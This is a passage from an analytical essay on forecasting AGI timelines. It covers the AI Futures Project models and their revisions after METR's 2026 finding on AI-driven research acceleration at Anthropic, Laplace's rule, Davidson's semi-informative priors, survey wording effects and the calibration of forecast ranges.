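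The three methods fed into the same equations for how AI speeds up research, and the same person chose the inputs for each. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. The methods' agreement was therefore weak evidence that the choice of anchor mattered little, and almost no evidence that the equations were right.

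### Correcting the output by judgement

A forecaster can also adjust the model's answer by hand. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic published both their models' outputs and what they called all-things-considered forecasts. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 using the list of gaps and 2030 overall. This adjustment was separate from the list's row for unknown unknowns, and larger than the median of 5.5 months that Lifland had given that row.

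Lifland made a similar correction to the new model's forecast in December 2025, moving the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. Lifland wrote that the instinct to push the first forecast later now looked right, but made a smaller correction for undiscovered mistakes in the new model because the group had tested it much better.

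Kokotajlo kept the median at the model's value and moved probability towards both ends, with a 9% chance of very rapid change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. This fits Ord and colleagues' symmetric formula better. Expecting undiscovered mistakes does not by itself justify expecting that fixing them will make the date later, and Lifland had only one earlier model to learn from. No superhuman coder had arrived when Lifland judged that the first correction had worked, so the only evidence was that Lifland's later opinion agreed with the earlier one.

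By August 2026, a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had joined and made a first set of estimates for the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead found the model too confident and lowered its probability of AGI by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. One can test a correction like this by solving the formula for the probabilities without the model. If Halstead trusted the model at 80%, those probabilities would be 20% by 2030 and about 40% by 2035. Anyone who finds those figures too low would need to make a smaller correction or trust the model less.

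Median forecasts had been moving earlier all year. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

### A curve that reached infinity

Corrections by hand do not show which part of a model is wrong. In 2025, an outside critic, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, found one such part in the simpler *AI 2027* model, the shape of its growth curves. titotal objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had given little support for that shape.

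The simpler model extended METR's trend in time horizons. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that the trend would speed up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling took 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. Added up for ever, these come to

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On this curve, AI therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever horizon it starts from. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median of 2035 for a superhuman coder. The forecasters had varied the doubling time between runs but fixed the 10%, although it mattered as much as almost anything else in the model.

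Lifland and Jurkovic had reasons to expect some speeding up. The recent doublings METR measured had been faster than older ones, and they thought going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might need fewer new skills than going from one day to two. The AI Futures Project later added that an AI which outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so the trend must eventually shoot upwards. Titotal replied that countless curves speed up, and that such arguments give no reason to choose the one in the model. This objection seems right. A recent run of quick doublings might equally mean that progress had settled at a faster steady pace.

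The forecasters accepted part of titotal's criticism. They dropped one argument for the speeding-up curve, agreed that a graph they had shared on social media did not show a typical run of the model, and awarded titotal $500. Lifland's revised model, dated May 2025, also treated the rate of speeding up as uncertain. The median moved from 2027 to 2029, and the top of the 80% interval from 2039 to 2052.

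Titotal and the forecasters disagreed on the larger question of whether to rely on such models. Titotal thought people should not base life decisions on models that lack strong conceptual or empirical support. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replies that the alternative to modelling is intuition, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. The episode supports this defence, since titotal could find the flaw only because the forecasters had published their equations. It also supports titotal's view, because readers saw the curve in a polished graph and few would have checked the code.

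Forecasters can test the shape of a curve by fitting it to part of the data and seeing how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* did this for four measures of AI progress. Three showed strong evidence of a speed-up, apparently because of models that reason in steps. Across those three, a pair of separate straight trends predicted best. This suggests that progress shifted to a faster but steady pace. It gives no special support to a curve that accelerates toward infinity, though a few years of data cannot rule one out.

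### November 2026

The largest test of the AI Futures Model so far came from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, which used Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

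Lifland and colleagues derived the AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times from these figures. As a rough check, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times. In Kokotajlo's August version of their model, the most aggressive version, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

The model did include AI's help with research, but the 2025 forecast had moved later partly because the model used a smaller speed-up from AI before AI could fully automate coding. The group had corrected a real bug and a real omission, but METR's evidence suggests that its estimate of this speed-up ended up further from the truth. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula includes a term for the event happening when the argument fails.

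In one of their two responses, Lifland and colleagues set the full model aside and extended simpler trends to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
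| Speed-up of software research for each point on the test index | July or December 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| A toy model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR | February 2027 |

(Research taste is skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Davidson's toy model assumes that AI can keep improving itself through software alone.)

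The last row shows their other response. The full model simulates many runs, each with its own inputs. They left the inputs and equations unchanged, discarded every run in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match METR's figure, and took the median date from the remaining runs.

Weighing everything, all of them judged 2027 the likely year, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who had expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. If they are right, the 2025 model's date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder was probably already too late, and Lifland's correction to 2030 moved it in the wrong direction.

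### How firm was the evidence?

The 1.7 is an estimate that depends on another estimate, METR's figure for the total acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. With a total of 1.4, the same simple sum would leave only about 1.3 for AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less closely tuned to tests than other companies' models.

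Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The measurements also come mainly from tasks with clear answers.

METR's published data points are consistent with more than one explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and suggests a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier slope. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump combined with this moderate acceleration fitted quite well. The distinction matters a good deal for forecasts because a jump brings later dates forward by a fixed amount, while a faster slope brings more distant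 dates forward by more.

At the other extreme, the acceleration could compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation would then imply superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is a reason to take compounding seriously, though METR's assessment could not include a bottleneck that nobody has identified.

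### Filtering a model after a miss

If the equations are right, Bayesian updating requires filtering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 10,000 runs match the new evidence. The forecaster has learned that the world is like one of those 300 and should use only them. The low match rate is not a reason to do otherwise, since events with a 3% chance do happen.

A filtered model can explain a surprise only in the ways its equations allow. For example, a model of a car journey might let the speed vary but fix the route. It predicts that each half will take an hour, but the car is halfway after 30 minutes. The only runs that match have the car going twice as fast, so the filtered model predicts that the second half will also take 30 minutes. If the driver instead found a shortcut in the first half, the second half will still take an hour.

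In the AI Futures Model, the runs that survived filtering usually had AI with high research taste. In the median case, AI's taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026, which helps to explain why the filtered date was as early as February 2027. Epoch AI's test models had difficulty matching a recent human invention, which is some evidence against the claim that AI's taste is already this high. If it was lower and something else raised the pace, there is no longer a basis for the February date.

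Lifland and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, keeping only runs in which AI's contribution was 1.2 times in May and 1.7 times in November. The forecast dates moved later because the rise between those months was slower than in most of the runs that matched November alone. A forecast that changes when one more fact is added is a weak basis for a precise date, but the change also shows that filtering can correct the forecast as data accumulate.

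Filtering on its own leaves out the possibility that the miss discredits the model. Suppose that before November a forecaster had 80% trust in a model that gave the speed-up a 4% chance. The remaining 20% went to alternatives that gave it 30%. The overall chance was

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30% = 9.2%.

Only 3.2 points of that 9.2% came from the model, so once the speed-up has happened, trust in the model should fall to 3.2 / 9.2, or 35%.

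This assumes that the speed-up certainly happened. If the forecaster is only 70% sure that it was as large as 1.7, the answer is a mixture. Had the speed-up been smaller, the model would have predicted well and trust in it would have risen to 85%. So the new level of trust is

0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 85% = 50%.

The 30% that the alternatives gave the event is easy to inflate in hindsight. Once the event has happened, anyone can think of an alternative that would have made it nearly certain, and an alternative that gave it 90% would have cut trust in the model to 15%. The fair figure is the probability the alternatives implied in August, which is hard to recover unless the forecaster wrote it down at the time.

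At 35% trust, the filtered model should supply about a third of the new forecast. Suppose it gives an 85% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and the alternatives, after taking account of the same evidence, give 50%. The overall chance is

0.35 × 85% + 0.65 × 50% = 62%.

Lifland and colleagues did something like this informally when they compared the filtered model with simpler models. They also looked for what had gone wrong in the equations and inputs, but called that analysis highly preliminary. The simpler models are a useful check because most of them ignore any further speed-up from automation, but they are not independent arguments, since several use measurements or surveys from the same company.

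Other forecasters revised their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Mowshowitz also thought many of the revisions were overdue, because AI companies had been describing similar speeds for months. On that view, the error in the 4% estimate came more from the evidence put into the equations than from the equations themselves.

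### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

All these dates depend on conditions, which have changed over time. The forecast of April 2025 assumed no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. By contrast, half of the ten conditions in the 2043 estimate concerned events of this kind. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues decided to forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they had not been clear about this before. Their earlier documentation implied that they had adjusted for slowdowns, but some of them had assumed there would be none.

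A forecast that assumes no slowdown is useful to someone deciding whether to have one, because that person needs to know what will happen otherwise. It is much less useful to a company that wants to know when AGI will arrive. This difference became more important in 2026, when proposals to slow or "pace" AI development became an active political issue. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) linked METR's finding to those calls on the day the finding appeared. Lifland and colleagues used their new dates to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they persuade enough people, their forecast's assumption of no slowdown will be false.

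The chance of a slowdown also depends on how fast AI is moving. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that technology is on course for a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. If it is, there is a 40% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to delay the milestone beyond that date. If it is not, they have less reason to act, and the chance of a slowdown is 10%. (The figures are invented.)

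The overall chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is then 60% × 60%, or 36%. If we used only the overall 28% chance of a slowdown and assumed that it was unrelated to the speed of progress, we would get 60% × 72%, or 43%.

The wording of the condition also matters, and readers could easily take two different conditions to mean the same thing. In this example, the probability is 60% "if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible" but 36 / 72, or 50%, "given that no slowdown happens", because the absence of a slowdown is a sign that AI was not moving so fast.

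A forecaster can avoid the confusion by publishing three figures: the chance that AGI arrives by a given date if no one deliberately slows its development, the chance of a deliberate slowdown if AGI is on course to arrive by that date, and the overall chance that it arrives by then. If a deliberate slowdown happened, no one could score the first figure directly, but the other two could still turn out to be badly wrong.

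## Long tails, the chance of never, and forecasts from elapsed time

Most published timelines rise to a peak within a few years and then fall slowly over decades. Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces forecasts by several individuals and by Metaculus users. Their dates differ widely, but the curves all have roughly this shape.

### Why the peak comes early

Forecasts have long tails partly because a wait can't be shorter than zero but has no upper limit, and forecasters often estimate it by multiplying uncertain quantities. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is eight years, and three independent factors are each equally likely to halve or double it. The wait is then 1 year (a one in eight chance), 4 years (three in eight), 16 years (three in eight) or 64 years (one in eight). The shortest wait is 7 years below the best guess, and the longest is 56 years above it. With many such factors, the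 result approaches a lognormal distribution, which Lifland and Jurkovic used for unlisted gaps.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, gave a further reason in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). The computing power used to train the best models had been growing more than fourfold a year, but Patel thought limits on chips, electricity and money would end this growth by about 2030. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones, so the chance of AGI in any one year would fall sharply.

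To see the effect, suppose that from the start of 2027 each fourfold increase in computing power has a 10% chance of being enough for AGI. The table compares growth that continues at one fourfold increase a year with growth that slows after 2030 to one every five years. (The figures are invented.)

| | Growth continues | Growth slows after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2027 | 2027 |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 34% | 34% |
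| Median | mid-2033 | late 2043 |
| Average | 2036 | 2061 |
| 90% date | late 2048 | 2120 |

If growth slows, the annual chance of arrival drops from about 7% in 2030 to 1.4% in 2031. The slowdown moves the median by ten years and the 90% date by more than 70, but doesn't change the most likely year.

A reader who had worked on *AI 2027* replied to Patel that AI would speed up the search for better algorithms once it could do the coding. If so, the drop after 2030 might never happen. Patel's argument therefore supports a long tail mainly if AI has not greatly sped up research by then.

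People easily mistake the most likely year in a forecast for the whole forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published the scenario and that their medians were somewhat later.

Forecasters usually have reasons for the early part of their probability curve, such as a trend or a list of abilities AI still lacks, but few have any account of what AI researchers would be working on in the 2060s. Much of the probability they give to such late dates is for obstacles they can't name, and the median may not show how much.

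Suppose the forecast with continued growth also includes a 10% chance that an unlisted obstacle delays AGI by 50 years. The median moves only about a year later, but the 90% date moves from 2048 to 2077 and the average moves five years later. If the forecast instead includes a 10% chance of an unlisted shortcut that brings AGI in 2027, the median moves about a year earlier, and the chance of AGI in 2027 nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. The average moves by less than a year, because the shortcut can bring AGI forward by only a few years. Looking at the average is therefore a much less sensitive way to check for the effect of a shortcut than for that of an obstacle.

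### The chance of never

AGI might never arrive because it is impossible, because governments ban it permanently, or because a catastrophe ends the research.

A large survey shows why a chance of "never" leaves a forecast without an average date. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Some respondents answered "never" or "infinity" when asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the analysts replaced these answers with 100 million years.

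*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. Asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance that machines could do every occupation, respondents gave a median answer of 70 years and an average of about 784,000. Roughly 390 people received that version of the question, so three answers of "never" could account for nearly all of that average. Grace and colleagues avoided the problem in their main results by averaging the probabilities for each date instead of the dates.

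The probability that AGI never arrives should also change as time passes. Suppose a forecaster puts it at 10% and assigns half of the remaining 90% to arrival by the end of 2035.

| Outcome | Chance now | Chance if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2035 | 45% | 0% |
| Later | 45% | 82% |
| Never | 10% | 18% |

By the end of 2035, the forecaster has ruled out 45 of the original 100 percentage points. The 10 points on "never" are now 10 of the remaining 55, or 18%. If half of the remaining probability of arrival was on dates up to 2050 and AGI had not arrived by then, the probability of "never" would rise to 10 / 32.5, or 31%.

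The size of the change depends on how likely the forecaster thought AGI was by 2035. Someone who also started with a 10% chance of "never", but put only a tenth of the remaining probability on AGI by 2035, would raise "never" to just 11%. People who forecast early dates should therefore learn more from a decade without AGI than people who forecast late ones.

This calculation treats every reason for "never" alike, which is too simple if the forecaster knows why AGI has not arrived. Suppose governments ban large training runs in 2028. The absence of AGI in 2035 would then be weak evidence that AGI is impossible, but the ban would be a reason to consider a permanent ban more likely.

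### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should lead nearly everyone to adopt a broad distribution. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Both camps had moved their dates earlier as evidence came in, so stubbornness doesn't explain the disagreement. A forecaster with a narrow range has to believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Ord thinks this is unreasonable, because in a disagreement between equals the other person is closer to the truth about half the time.

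Many individual experts also have broad distributions, even Kokotajlo, who was known for early dates. Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve by US presidential term, giving 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Anyone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is broader still. Its median is 2038, and its 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, or about 2029 to 2126. Ord imagines a policymaker who finally understands such a curve and concludes that the forecaster has "no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks this conclusion understates the information in the curve but summarizes it much better than a single number of years would.

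Disagreement doesn't always justify a broad forecast. Suppose the evidence everyone shares gives even odds of AGI by 2035, and two experts each hold a separate piece of evidence that is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. Each expert's forecast is 75%, and so is the average. But someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds by nine and forecast 90%. Averaging forecasts can therefore overstate the uncertainty when each expert knows something the others don't. In public arguments about AGI, experts have mostly seen the same trends and test results, and they disagree about what these imply. That supports Ord's argument, although employees of AI companies do have private evidence.

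A wide forecast can also hide information. Imagine one forecaster who is sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2031 and another who is sure that it will arrive between 2040 and 2060. A listener who can't tell which is right should give each a 50% chance. The combined forecast then runs from 2027 to 2060, with no probability on the years 2032 to 2039. A smooth curve over the whole range would hide this gap and the fact that we will know by the end of 2031 which forecaster was wrong.

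Readers can tell little from the ends of an interval about how probability is spread between them. Two people could both give Ord's range of 3 to 100 years while one has a median of 6 years and the other 50. Ord gives more detail, including a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, and readers need figures like that to use the forecast.

Since Ord wrote, some forecasters have become more confident. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported that better evidence had made them "somewhat more confident" even though their dates had hardly moved. By then Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder covered just over three years, though Lifland's still covered 43 years. In November, METR's findings at Anthropic led the group to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

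This is only a partial objection to Ord, since a broad distribution is supposed to narrow when good evidence arrives. But new evidence might also widen it. The AI Futures Project said another year of data would probably reduce the uncertainty in its forecast if the expected date stayed the same or moved earlier. If the date moved later, the uncertainty might grow, because it would be spread over more years and because computing power and the number of researchers would be growing more slowly by then. Forecasters who were confident in late 2026 could therefore become less certain if progress in 2027 is disappointing.

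Forecasters who assume a long right tail should consider the left tail just as carefully. Ratios are better than years for comparing the two, because a 12-year wait can lengthen by 88 years but can't shorten by more than 12. In Ord's forecast, the 10% date comes after a quarter of the median wait and the 90% date after about eight times the median wait, so even in ratios the distribution leaves more room for delay than for surprise progress. Slower growth in later decades and the chance that AGI never arrives could justify this asymmetry. But a forecaster who had widened the distribution only to allow for unforeseen obstacles would produce the same asymmetry, and the speed-up METR found in 2026 shows that unexpectedly fast progress can surprise even people who expect early dates.

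### Forecasting without a route

One way to forecast AGI is to use only the number of years people have tried and failed to build it, ignoring how they might succeed. Laplace's rule makes this possible because it can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

The rule assumes that each year of research has the same chance of success, *p*, and that nobody knows what *p* is. Before the research starts, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a known *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging this over all the possible values of *p* gives

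1 / (*n* + 1).

In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1 / (*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by the chance of the first *n* failures gives the chance that *m* more years will fail, once *n* years already have:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

The chance of success within those *m* years is whatever remains:

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

By the end of 2026, researchers will have been trying to build AGI for 70 years, since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. If they have not succeeded by then, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10 / 81, or 12%.

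The full distribution has an extremely long tail. Its median is 71 years away, and its 80% interval runs from about 8 to 639 years. The rule gives no probability to "never", yet the average wait is infinite because the probability of very long waits declines so slowly.

The result depends heavily on when the count begins. Someone might start in 2000, on the grounds that researchers could not afford as much computing power as a human brain has before then. That leaves 26 years of failure and gives a 27% chance for the next ten years. Starting in 1800, with the Industrial Revolution, gives a 4% chance.

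What counts as one attempt, or trial, can matter even more. Counting months instead of years changes almost nothing, since 840 failed months and 120 more to come still give 12%. But suppose each trial is one researcher's year of work, and researchers do as much work in the next ten years as in the past 70. Then there are as many trials to come as have failed, and the chance of success is about 50%.

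### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson examined forecasting AGI from elapsed time in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. The report defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule, applied to the 64 years of failure up to the end of 2020, gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this was too high, because in 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years becomes 99%. Nobody should have been so confident about an ambitious research project, and 64 years of failure don't fully correct for such an extreme starting point.

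The solution was to choose a more sensible chance of success for the first trial. If that chance is 1/*N*, then in the simplest version of Davidson's method the chance of success within *m* more years, after *n* failures, is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice for *N* was 300, which gives a 4% chance (16 / 379) of AGI by 2036. In 1956, the same choice would have implied a 25% chance of success within 100 years.

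Davidson supported this range with comparisons he called fairly weak. One was a list of 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which had taken a median of 75 years. Davidson thought *N* could reasonably be from 100 to 1,000, depending on how much weight a forecaster gives to such successes. He called the results "semi-informative priors", because they use some general knowledge about research but are only a starting point to be updated with other evidence.

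Years of failure have little effect once *N* is large. When *N* is 300, the 64 failed years lower the chance of success in the next year from 1 in 300 to only 1 in 364. Someone who gives AGI a very low chance therefore can't rely mainly on the argument that researchers have been promising it since the 1950s. They must also have reason to think it looked extremely difficult from the start.

Davidson also counted trials by growth in researcher-years and in computing power. Both were growing fast, so many of the trials would fall in the years just ahead. With central inputs, researcher-years gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and computing power gave 15%. Davidson then weighted the versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights for how well each version had predicted the failure to build AGI so far.

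| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in the first year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| When the count starts | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The method has the advantage of needing no list of steps, so forecasters cannot leave one out. Like Flyvbjerg's uplifts, it draws on past projects whose results already include the effects of surprises. Surprises that make AGI unlike those projects, such as AI doing the research itself, could still make its forecasts wrong.

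This method ignores all evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. Davidson warned in 2021 that this made the estimates for the next few years too high, since the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, the ignored evidence suggests that near-term estimates are too low, because AI systems have proved famous open conjectures and are speeding up AI research. The method also can't distinguish a slightly easier version of AGI from a slightly harder one, or represent a belief that AGI will probably come between 2050 and 2070 but not before.

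The central figure of 8% is still useful for showing how strong other evidence must be to justify a higher forecast. Moving from 8% to 50% multiplies the odds by 11.5. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's 8% and now gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 is therefore judging the AI developments since that estimate to be 11.5 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. That seems defensible after the results of 2026, but reaching 99% would require further evidence that multiplies the odds by about another hundred.

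### How wording moves the answer

Forecasters can also ask experts for their distributions and combine them. The 2023 survey shows how much the result depends on the question. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt.

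The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour. The two dates should have been close, because an occupation is made up of tasks. The gap is wider at higher probabilities. The 10% dates were 2027 and 2037, and Adamczewski puts the 80% dates at 2110 and 2843.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differed, but they suggest several possible reasons:

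- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, people had to consider particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name one that machines would be among the last to take over.
- People may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations.
- Some may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

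The last mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it in their review of AGI forecasting. They describe the date for full automation as depending on economic deployment, which people answering the question were told to ignore.

The forecasts also depended on the form in which respondents gave them. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within certain numbers of years. Adamczewski reports these median answers.

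| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 20 | 30% |
| Machines can do every occupation | 70 | 2% |

People with a settled distribution in mind would have given a 50% chance in the top right cell. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers about tasks, the median was 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 for people who gave probabilities. They weighted the two groups equally because they did not know which form of question produced more accurate answers.

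The way analysts combine the answers can also change the tail. Suppose two experts give a 95% chance of full automation by 2100 and a third gives 5%. The average is 65%, while the median is 95%. If the first two stay at 95%, the average can't reach 80% until the third reaches 50%, so a few firm sceptics can push the 80% date centuries into the future. The survey's original analysis averaged the probabilities. Adamczewski used medians and merged the answers on tasks and occupations, which gave a 50% date of 2073 and an 80% date of 2103, but had very little confidence that medians were the better choice.

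Adamczewski also found that, of seven articles that cited either date, six gave only the date for tasks and none gave only the date for occupations. Readers who know only the date for tasks, 2047, have therefore seen the earlier of two very inconsistent answers.

Newer surveys have asked different people different questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a 2025 survey by AI Digest gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work. Epoch AI describes the survey as a way of tracking something like the "AI 2027 worldview", so it probably attracted more people who already expected AGI soon than a survey of researchers at large conferences would.

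Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a very good professional (better than 90% of the field) on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. It asked when most members of its own panel would agree that such a system exists. Agreement might take years, so the answers could be later than the respondents' dates for AGI itself.

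The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming agreement by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that agreement comes this century, which they give an 80% chance. Without that assumption, their chance of agreement is 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (80% × 75%). The overall median is therefore roughly 2058, since the calculation combines median answers to separate questions. A headline that gave 2050 as the even-odds date for AGI would be about eight years too early for agreement, which is what the panel was asked about. The even-odds date for AGI itself might still be earlier than 2050.

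## How past forecast ranges have held up

Testing whether a forecaster's ranges are reliable requires comparing many of them with what happened. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if about 80% of their 80% intervals contain the true value. AGI will have at most one arrival date, so the evidence has to come from forecasts on other questions.

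### Scoring a range

Forecasters can easily fake calibration by giving uninformative ranges. Someone asked for ten 80% intervals could give eight that run from zero to a trillion and two that are certain to miss. The forecaster would be perfectly calibrated because eight of the ten intervals would contain the true value.

The interval score prevents this by adding the width of a range to a penalty for missing. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance missed:

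score = width + 10 × distance missed.

Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 10-year range and the milestone arrives three years after it ends, the score is 10 + 10 × 3, or 40. A 30-year range that contains the date scores 30.

The factor of ten gives forecasters a reason to publish the range they believe in. Moving the end of a range one year later always adds one penalty point, but removes ten if the milestone arrives after the new end date. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a later arrival is above 10%, so forecasters should end the range at the date by which they think the milestone is 90% likely to have arrived. For the same reason, they should start the range at their 10% date.

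A narrow range that misses the outcome can still score better than a wide range that contains it. In the August forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published for the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's 80% interval is about 3 years wide and Lifland's about 43. If the milestone arrived in January 2032, Kokotajlo's interval would miss by 21 months and score 21, while Lifland's would score 43 (lower is better). Kokotajlo would keep the better score for any arrival up to about April 2034, but would score about 300 if the milestone arrived in January 2060. One result is therefore weak evidence of who chose the better range.

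Even ten results may be too few to judge a forecaster's calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals for ten unrelated questions, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer of them will contain the true value.

### Overprecision

Howard Raiffa and Marc Alpert ran one of the first large tests of how often people's ranges contain the true value. They asked Harvard business students to estimate quantities such as the number of foreign cars imported into the United States, and to give limits that almost certainly contained the true value. The true value should have fallen outside the limits at most 20 times in 1,000, but it did so 426 times. In other groups, feedback on earlier answers cut the share of misses from 34% to 19%, which was still far too many.

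Psychologists now call this overprecision, which means being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. It differs from optimism because someone can be overprecise about a date that is too late as easily as one that is too early.

Professionals also give ranges that are too narrow. The economists Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,000 forecasts of the next year's stock market return from American finance executives. Only 36% of the executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return. If their errors followed a bell curve centred on their best guesses, the ranges should have been about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of the returns. But all the executives who answered in the same quarter were forecasting the same return, so one crash could make hundreds of them wrong together, and the study effectively contains only a few dozen independent tests.

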